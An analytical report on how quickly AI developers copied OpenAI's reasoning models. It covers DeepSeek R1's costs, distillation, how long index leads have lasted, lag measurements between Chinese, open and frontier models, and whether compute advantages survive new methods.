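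R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It later added about 800,000 more examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and general conversation, but scored only about two points higher on the AIME, at 79.8%.

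### Who matched what

The table gives the order of releases. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI has not calculated for every model.

| Date | Model | What it roughly matched | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | – | 135 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | o1-preview, on AIME and MATH | – |
| Late November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | o1-preview, on AIME and MATH | – |
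| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | – | 142 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1-preview, on the index | 136 (January version) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1, on mathematics and some coding tests | 139 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | o1, on AIME, MATH and Codeforces | – |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI Grok 3 | Close to o1, on the index | 139 (April version) |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1, on the index | 142 |

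The November models matched o1-preview only on a narrow range of tests. Alibaba's model scored 50% on the AIME and 90.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while o1-preview scored 44.6% and 85.5%. But OpenAI already had a better model when it announced o1-preview. That same day, it published scores for the unfinished o1, which reached 74.4% on the AIME.

The same objection applies to R1, though less strongly. R1 did match the finished o1 on several tests. By DeepSeek's figures, it scored 79.8% on the AIME to o1's 79.2%, and the two were about level at fixing real software faults. But o1 was ahead on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 75.7% to 71.5%, and on a test of factual recall by 47% to 30%. OpenAI had also announced o3 a month before R1 came out. That model, released in April 2025, scored 147 on the index, about seven points above R1.

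Release dates may have hidden rivals' progress too. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thought it was safe to assume that almost every large developer had a model at o1's level internally by January 2025. He may have been right, but his claim can't be checked from Google's and Anthropic's public models.

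OpenAI's rivals compared less well with o1 on newer questions. *Control-R* (2025) reports results on the first part of the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release. o1 scored 78%, R1 65%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 52% and Alibaba's preview model 37%. The exam has only 15 questions, so the 13-point gap between o1 and R1 amounts to two questions. But *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared the new exam with questions from 1983 to 2024. Scores for reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic fell by 7% to 30%, and o1's fell least. The rivals had probably tuned their models more closely to familiar kinds of question, so the older tests exaggerated how far they had caught up.

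### How large the improvement was

Reasoning models beat ordinary models that had used far more training compute. Epoch AI estimated this advantage by calculating how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pre-training compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute GPT-4o had used. On the GPQA benchmark, this gave a roughly ninefold compute-equivalent gain.

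Other pairs of models and other tests gave gains from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The gain was larger where answers were easy to check. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was four times as large on a practice version of the AIME as on GPQA. Scores hardly changed on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including a test of creative writing and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. OpenAI had also found little improvement in personal writing and editing. Many real tasks have no answer a program can check, so the average over benchmarks probably overstates how much reasoning helped in ordinary use.

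The estimate has several problems. Part of the gain comes from using more compute on each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and Epoch AI attributes about half of its gain to this extra thinking and half to training. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which ordinary model each reasoning model started from. The curve also ignores other improvements made in the same period, and a very large gain may imply a pre-training run that needs more text than exists. Ten is therefore a rough figure for mathematics and science, and it doesn't apply to language models in general.

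Even so, a ten-point gain was enough to change how developers who had adopted the method ranked against those who hadn't. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training. It scored 137 on the index, slightly below DeepSeek's R1, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. DeepSeek couldn't have afforded to train a model like GPT-4.5, but the new method let it reach a similar score.

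### What R1 and o1 cost

DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for R1's final training, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. This figure excludes the cost of the base model, trial runs on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, and staff.

| | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | $202,000 | Final run |
| Examples for R1 | $10,000 | Generating them |
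| R1 | $82,000 | Final run |
| V3, the base model | About $5.6 million | Training, but not earlier research |
| R1's development after V3 | Low millions, perhaps $10 million | Outside estimate that includes research |
| o1's development | Hundreds of millions | Outside guess that includes years of research |

The last two rows come from Second Thoughts, which takes the estimate for R1 from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The guess for o1 is based on little more than OpenAI's size and the years it spent on the project. The figure for V3 comes from *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), which notes that some people doubted it.

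Reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of what DeepSeek used for pre-training. V3, the base model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would then have taken about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training compute, but Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely needed less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built from.

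So the final training run was cheap for both companies, and the large difference was in research spending. OpenAI had to pay for ideas that failed, while DeepSeek could skip at least some of them. One participant at a Chinese investors' meeting in January 2025 said that followers needed only a tenth of the compute, but that the next step might not happen without the explorers' spending.

### Why copying took so little time

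OpenAI gave a large hint in its announcement, which said that o1 learned through reinforcement learning on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and that its scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage", but printed several complete examples in the announcement. In October, three OpenAI researchers gave a talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), describing how reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break problems into steps and correct its errors.

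Hendrycks thought that this demonstration helped rivals most, because it persuaded companies to set up teams to replicate o1. Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly wrote that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". Cottier found that with GPT-3, too, the news that a very large model worked helped rivals more than the details did. Hendrycks also thought that details had leaked through conversations in San Francisco, including which approaches were dead ends. One of these was tree search, in which a program explores many branching lines of reasoning.

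But R1 drew partly on DeepSeek's own earlier research. DeepSeek had published its group-relative method early in 2024, months before o1-preview, and Hendrycks noted that its papers from that year show it was already working on reasoning through reinforcement learning. The four months between o1-preview and R1 therefore show how long a well-prepared team took to finish, and a developer starting from nothing in September would have needed longer. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a form of distillation, but nobody has shown how much this contributed, if it happened.

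Rivals also already had the most expensive ingredient, a strong base model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* stresses that reasoning training needs a very strong one. Mercer and colleagues report that researchers had tried similar methods two years earlier with much worse results, and that people assumed weaker base models were the reason. Weaker base models may also explain why nobody had produced a reasoning model sooner, which had puzzled Second Thoughts. By late 2024, several companies had spent years and large sums catching up with GPT-4, and each could add reasoning training to a model it already owned.

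The recipe was also simple. DeepSeek and Moonshot each got close to o1 without tree search or a second network to estimate advantages. Five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a small replication. Using only 8,000 mathematics problems, they raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. That was still far below R1-Zero's 78%, but most of the difference probably came from the base model.

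Finally, OpenAI had not yet spent much on this kind of training, so rivals could afford to match it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote after R1's release that the industry was at a temporary "crossover point". He argued that several companies could make good reasoning models while the training was small, but that this would soon end as everyone scaled it up. Anthropic had far more compute than DeepSeek, so he stood to benefit if he was right, but his prediction was specific enough to check.

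### What changed when developers scaled it up

Developers scaled up quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and Khatri and colleagues describe a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Their own study used more than 400,000 chip-hours to investigate how results improve with compute. They trained models on mathematics problems and found that the share of problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

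R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Different recipes had different ceilings, and the best one at small scale wasn't always the best at large scale. Suppose two recipes start at 20% and B is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there in 1,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 4,000 chip-hours to get halfway.

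| Chip-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 58% |

A developer limited to short runs would choose the first recipe, while one with a large cluster would discover that the second was better. This is another example of an improvement that depends on scale. Khatri and colleagues offer a partial remedy, since the early part of a run often predicts the rest. A curve they fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. But they discarded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run as unreliable, and many of their tests took 16,000 GPU-hours, which few universities could afford.

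The study's best recipe combined methods others had already published, and two of the most useful came from MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers with little compute. One was a different formula for updating the model. The other was to calculate the model's last layer more precisely, which raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. So a developer with little compute could still find important improvements, but those with more could use them in longer runs and on larger models, which had higher ceilings in the study.

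Reasoning makes compute more valuable after training too. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* cites a measurement that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens with reasoning as without it. A company with a good reasoning model but too few chips might be unable to offer it to many customers. Harder tasks also slow training, because each attempt takes longer to run and check. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for doing little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where R1 had barely improved on V3.

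The index broadly supports Amodei's prediction. In January 2025 R1 was 3 points behind o1, the best model then on sale. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145, almost 9 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154. The uncertainty range of the highest-scoring one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, slightly overlapped Gemini's. The gap doesn't seem to have kept growing, since downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026. It's hard to tell how much of the change came from reinforcement learning, because American developers had more compute for pre-training and experiments as well.

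More compute did not keep OpenAI ahead of its richest rivals. Google's first reasoning model was well behind o1, but by November 2025 Google had the highest score on the index. Compute was also not enough without reasoning training. Meta had vastly more compute than DeepSeek, but Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025 without reasoning training, scored 133, more than six points below R1. Second Thoughts reports that Meta had set up several "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's work, and quotes an anonymous post, allegedly by an employee, that blamed the company's poor organisation.

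## How fast know-how spreads and how long leads last

DeepSeek built R1 partly on its own research and partly on published papers. It may also have used gossip from San Francisco or the outputs of OpenAI's models. These sources provide different kinds of knowledge, and most are available to rich developers as well as poor ones. Copying narrows a gap only when it helps the follower more than the leader. In April 2026 Epoch AI used this test to examine whether copying could make up for having about a tenth of the compute of frontier developers.

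### What each channel can carry

A paper published with code can disclose a whole method, as Google's transformer paper did. Open weights, meaning a trained model's parameters that anyone can download, also provide the result of the training, so a rival can build on the model without paying for pre-training. But the largest developers read the same papers and can download the same models. DeepSeek has published its group-relative training method and a more efficient form of attention, and OpenAI or Google can use both at a scale DeepSeek can't afford.

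Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and how to keep a very large training run going. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to the much smaller Mistral, but that many also leave universities for the richest developers. Pay encourages moves to the richest developers. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring may therefore bring more knowledge to the leading developers than it takes away from them.

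Once rivals learn that something is possible, they know where to put their effort, even if they don't know how it was done. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic didn't release one until more than five months after the announcement. If the second-hand account is true, most of the visible lag came after Anthropic had worked out the method.

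Rivals can also reconstruct much of a method from public clues. After DeepMind showed what its protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 could do, outsiders knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which it published the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely a predicted protein shape matches the real one, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the academics used half as much compute as DeepMind. The details they lacked may account for much of the ten-point gap.

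Even so, followers still have to run their own experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, though they can draw on all of the frontier's published work. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research by 10%. The study measured market value rather than compute, but a spillover of that size seems unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

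### How much distillation is worth

Distillation is the channel most likely to favour the follower, because the follower has a stronger model to learn from and the leader doesn't. In the strict sense of the word, a student model learns from all the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the next token. Training reduces

L = −Σ p(x) · ln q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible token. A rival using a commercial model normally sees only the text it writes. For each token x in that text, the student's loss is −ln q(x). The teacher chooses x with probability p(x), so over many samples the average of these losses equals L. Training on text therefore has the same target as strict distillation, but the information is noisier and the student needs more of it.

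DeepSeek tried this with R1, training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The sizes below count the parameters each model uses per token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
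| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored far higher on the AIME than the 33.3% that the Hong Kong researchers got by training a model of the same size with reinforcement learning alone, although they used only 8,000 problems. How much of R1's performance a student keeps depends on the test. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge.

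The savings vary in the same way. Epoch AI calculated that without R1's help, the Qwen models would have needed several times as much pre-training to reach these scores on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. Broader comparisons suggest a smaller benefit. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat similar models while using a sixth as much training text, but other improvements contributed. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini scores about 4 points below GPT-5 on the Epoch index, and people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times.

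If every developer's effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is a year behind. If distillation triples its effective compute, its lag falls to ln(10/3) / ln(10) years, or a little over six months. The growth rate is only an assumption, but the example shows how distillation could nearly halve a lag without removing it.

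Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has happened. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used on the Qwen models. A joint report by two congressional committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026) concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the progress of one Chinese developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which is that it's very good at its work. Its GLM series goes back to March 2021 and includes GLM-130B, one of the models that caught up with GPT-3. Copying may also run the other way, since Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic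 trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

A student model may also lack skills that the teacher model was never prompted to demonstrate. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this as support for the American government's allegation that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic. That inference is weak, because CAISI, the American government's testing centre, based its overall hacking estimate for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and Moonshot may have concentrated on other skills.

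A firmer limit on distillation is that it works only after someone else has built a better model, so Epoch AI thinks a follower could pass the frontier only through its own inventions.

### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after it, up to June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The second- and third-longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1 and 96 days for o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

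Those last two runs were consecutive and together kept OpenAI in front for 194 days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. OpenAI retook the lead with o3 three weeks later and held it with a series of models for 216 days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Counting by model makes a developer that replaces its best model every two months look as if it keeps losing the lead. No developer has led for a year since OpenAI did with GPT-4, but OpenAI has twice led for more than six months.

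Some changes at the top are also too small to trust. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, even one well within the margin of error, and recalculates old scores as new results arrive. In its May 2026 data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Gemini, but in the June data Gemini scored slightly lower. Whether Google took the lead that February therefore depends on the version of the data.

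Developers behind the frontier have lagged by months rather than years. Open models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The Chinese lag is longer even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, partly because in 2023 and early 2024 Chinese models were further behind than the best open models from elsewhere.

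Two government bodies run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In July, CAISI (2026) rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar result from a September test of whether models can interpret photographs of half-built furniture.

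| Models behind the frontier | What the test covers | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, since 2023 | General index | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Open models, January–May 2026 | General index | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
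| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | Nearly 7 months |
| Open models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking index | Barry | 6–7 months |

Two newspaper figures from the same autumn seem to conflict but could both be right. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state press, reported in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind, the smallest gap on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible lag of up to nine months. A percentage difference in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores are rising, and it shrinks automatically as models approach the maximum score.

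### Why measurements of the same lag disagree

A lag can look backward or forward. Let F(t) be the frontier's best score at time t and O(t) the follower's. The backward lag, b, is how long ago the frontier had the follower's present score, so F(t − b) = O(t). The forward lag, w, is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's present score, so O(t + w) = F(t). If the gap is G points and both scores rise steadily, at g_F and g_O points a year, then

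b = G / g_F and w = G / g_O

The forward lag is longer when the follower improves more slowly. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, an 8-point gap gives a backward lag of about seven months. Epoch AI reports four months for the same gap because it uses a more lenient rule for what counts as catching up.

Because developers release models every few months, small differences in what counts as catching up can also change the measured lag substantially. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of OpenAI's o3 in December 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored higher than o3 in late January 2026. The lag behind o3 was seven and a half months if a near match counts, but more than nine if the follower must score higher.

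Different methods can give widely different results for the same model, as they did for Kimi K3. When the model was released, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) then measured its lag in several ways. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to short coding problems and to tasks that models carry out as agents, while the Epoch index has no hand-picked weights.

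| Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, against the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, between trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch index, against the nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch index, between trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Epoch index, forward lag behind Mythos Preview | 11 months |

The Epoch figures depend on a preliminary score, and the last row also depends on a forecast. Still, most of the difference between the first and third rows comes from the choice of tests, and developers can train towards the tests that people watch. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Barry's broader hacking index, the same model was at least six months behind.

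*How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them at least partly private. For each score, it measures the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones, possibly because open developers trained on questions like the public ones. The private figures may be a little too high, because testers often run open models through outside services that can degrade them, and because OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark. The gap on real work might be larger still, since companies with many business customers get more feedback from such work.

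### What could slow copying down

Developers could publish less, and some have. OpenAI described GPT-3's design but withheld GPT-4's, Alibaba has kept its best models closed since the middle of 2024, and Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without open weights. But there is no steady trend towards secrecy. Baidu was committed to closed models until R1's success persuaded it to open one, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open model. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but by October Barry ranked it the best open model at hacking. Withholding details also seems to delay competitors only briefly, judging by Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and by how close the RoseTTAFold team came to matching AlphaFold 2 without the withheld details.

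Keeping whole models private could matter more, because rivals can't distil from a model they can't use. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected outsiders on 7 April, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated score, to the public. Measured by the public release, a capability that Anthropic may have had in February appeared three and a half months later. Followers hold models back too, so the correct adjustment is

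true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If a follower with a public lag of five months released its model a month after finishing it, and the leader waited three and a half months, the true lag would be seven and a half months. scaling01 thinks the leading American developers were holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 appeared. Axios reported that some had slowed releases because of security risks.

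Governments and developers may also restrict distillation. The House committee report recommends penalizing "illicit extraction", and Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. In the earlier example, blocking distillation completely would increase the follower's lag from six months back to a year. Complete blocking is unlikely while developers sell their best models to millions of people. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens for its Qwen students. Even if a restriction stopped 90% of the traffic MiniMax allegedly collected, the remainder would be more than enough for a run of that size.

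Larger training runs make a method more expensive to copy, even when it is public. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in July to September 2026 alone. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Export controls on chips add to the difficulty, although Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips in. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said the gap with America may be widening.

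This hasn't stopped followers yet. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored almost the same, with about a seventh of the training compute if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. DeepSeek's chips and methods were good enough to match the earlier frontier, but by then OpenAI's newest model scored 11 points higher.

### Keeping pace without taking the lead

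All 17 models that led the index after GPT-4 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, three of the best-funded developers in the world. They overtake one another within months because each can copy the others and pay for the next training run. Chinese developers also copy well, but none of their models has topped the index. The short lags therefore show that the lead moves quickly among these three companies, which is a narrower conclusion than the common one that nobody can hold an advantage in AI.

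Reasoning models brought followers closer for a while. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. That fits Amodei's prediction that reasoning models would be cheap to copy only at first. The narrowing didn't reset leadership, because OpenAI introduced the method and led the index for most of the following year.

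Fast copying would also hurt a newcomer that found the next method. Google or OpenAI could learn from a neolab's demonstration, as DeepSeek learned from o1, and could hire some of its staff and study whatever it published. The neolab's lead might last no longer than o1's 98 days unless outsiders couldn't reconstruct its method, or it had enough money to keep improving the method while they tried.

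## Whether more compute helps under every paradigm

A newcomer's lead may last only until richer rivals copy its method, but to retake the lead, those rivals also need the method to work well on their larger clusters. The transformer did, and its advantage over older designs grew with compute. The next method is much less certain to behave the same way.

### How a copied method restores the old gap

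Suppose developer A has 100 units of compute and developer B has 10. B discovers a method that makes its compute ten times as effective, and A doesn't know about it yet. The two are now level, because B's 10 units do the work of 100 under the old method. A's lead after it copies the method depends on how large the gain is at A's scale.

| Situation | A, in old-method compute | B, in old-method compute | A's advantage |
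|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| Only B has the method | 100 | 100 | None |
| A copies it and gains tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |
| A copies it and gains twentyfold | 2,000 | 100 | 20 times |
| A copies it but gains only twofold | 200 | 100 | 2 times |

People who think compute decides leadership expect an incumbent with a large cluster to gain at least as much from a new method as the smaller developer that invented it. They have a good reason, because frontier developers will switch only to a method that beats the old one at the budgets they already use. The incumbent could also copy the method before the smaller developer could match its compute. Copying has usually taken months, while building a data centre as large as the incumbent's would take a year or more. But a method could beat the best existing models on a small budget and then improve very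 little with more compute, in which case most of the incumbent's cluster would add little.

Compute also helps a developer find new methods, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that when a method's gain grows with compute, the gain is easier to notice in larger experiments. In its example, nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient. Researchers with enough compute would hardly need good judgement to see that the transformer was better.

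### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
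| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, so a threefold efficiency gain that only SpaceXAI knew about would have more than made up the difference. Differences of this size don't seem to have produced long leads. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were probably within a few months of one another in capability. Developers outside this group, such as MiniMax and Zhipu, are much further behind.

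These totals exaggerate the gap in research compute. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve about a billion users. A neolab with no users could have put all of its compute into research, so with a tenth of OpenAI's total it would have had about a fifth of OpenAI's research compute.

The number of chips a company owns also differs from the number it can use for frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, the equivalent of 5 million H100s. But Google rents much of it to other companies and uses some of the rest for its own products, so Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that DeepMind gets slightly less than half of Google's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. The five developers together probably used less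 than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

In principle, a newcomer with a proven method and enough money could rent a large cluster. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Owning it hadn't made xAI the leader, and xAI rented it to a rival that had more use for the chips.

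Renting compute may get harder. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and the biggest developers' compute is growing faster than the total supply. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and their combined share grew by a third each year, they would have about two-fifths after two and a half years.

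### How the transformer's advantage grew

The best evidence that a gain can grow with compute is the comparison of LSTMs and transformers by Gundlach and colleagues. They started by undoing the transformer's smaller improvements, such as its methods for marking word order, keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and adjusting its parameters. The benefits of these improvements overlapped, so a modern transformer measured 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at the small scale tested, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate results.

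They then trained each design at many sizes and fitted a curve to its error, not counting the part that no model can remove. With C as the training compute, the results were

modern transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

early transformer: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements between them help about the same amount at any scale. The LSTM's error falls more slowly as compute grows. The compute an LSTM needs to match a modern transformer grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The estimated advantage therefore rose from 7.9 to 29 in the experiments and to about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017. In the earlier example, if B gained tenfold from a method like this, A would gain about 24-fold,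 a little more than in the twentyfold case.

The effect on the models' errors was smaller. Ten times the compute cuts an LSTM's removable error by 14% and a modern transformer's by 19%. The switch to transformers made a large budget more useful, but by much less than a jump from tenfold to 24-fold suggests.

### The correction to the scaling laws

The other change that depended on scale was a correction to OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws. Kaplan and his colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the model and the text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, and demonstrated this with a model called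 Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the original mistake partly to the small models used in the 2020 tests and to parameters that Kaplan's team had not counted.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much the correction was worth. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for a model's loss was right:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

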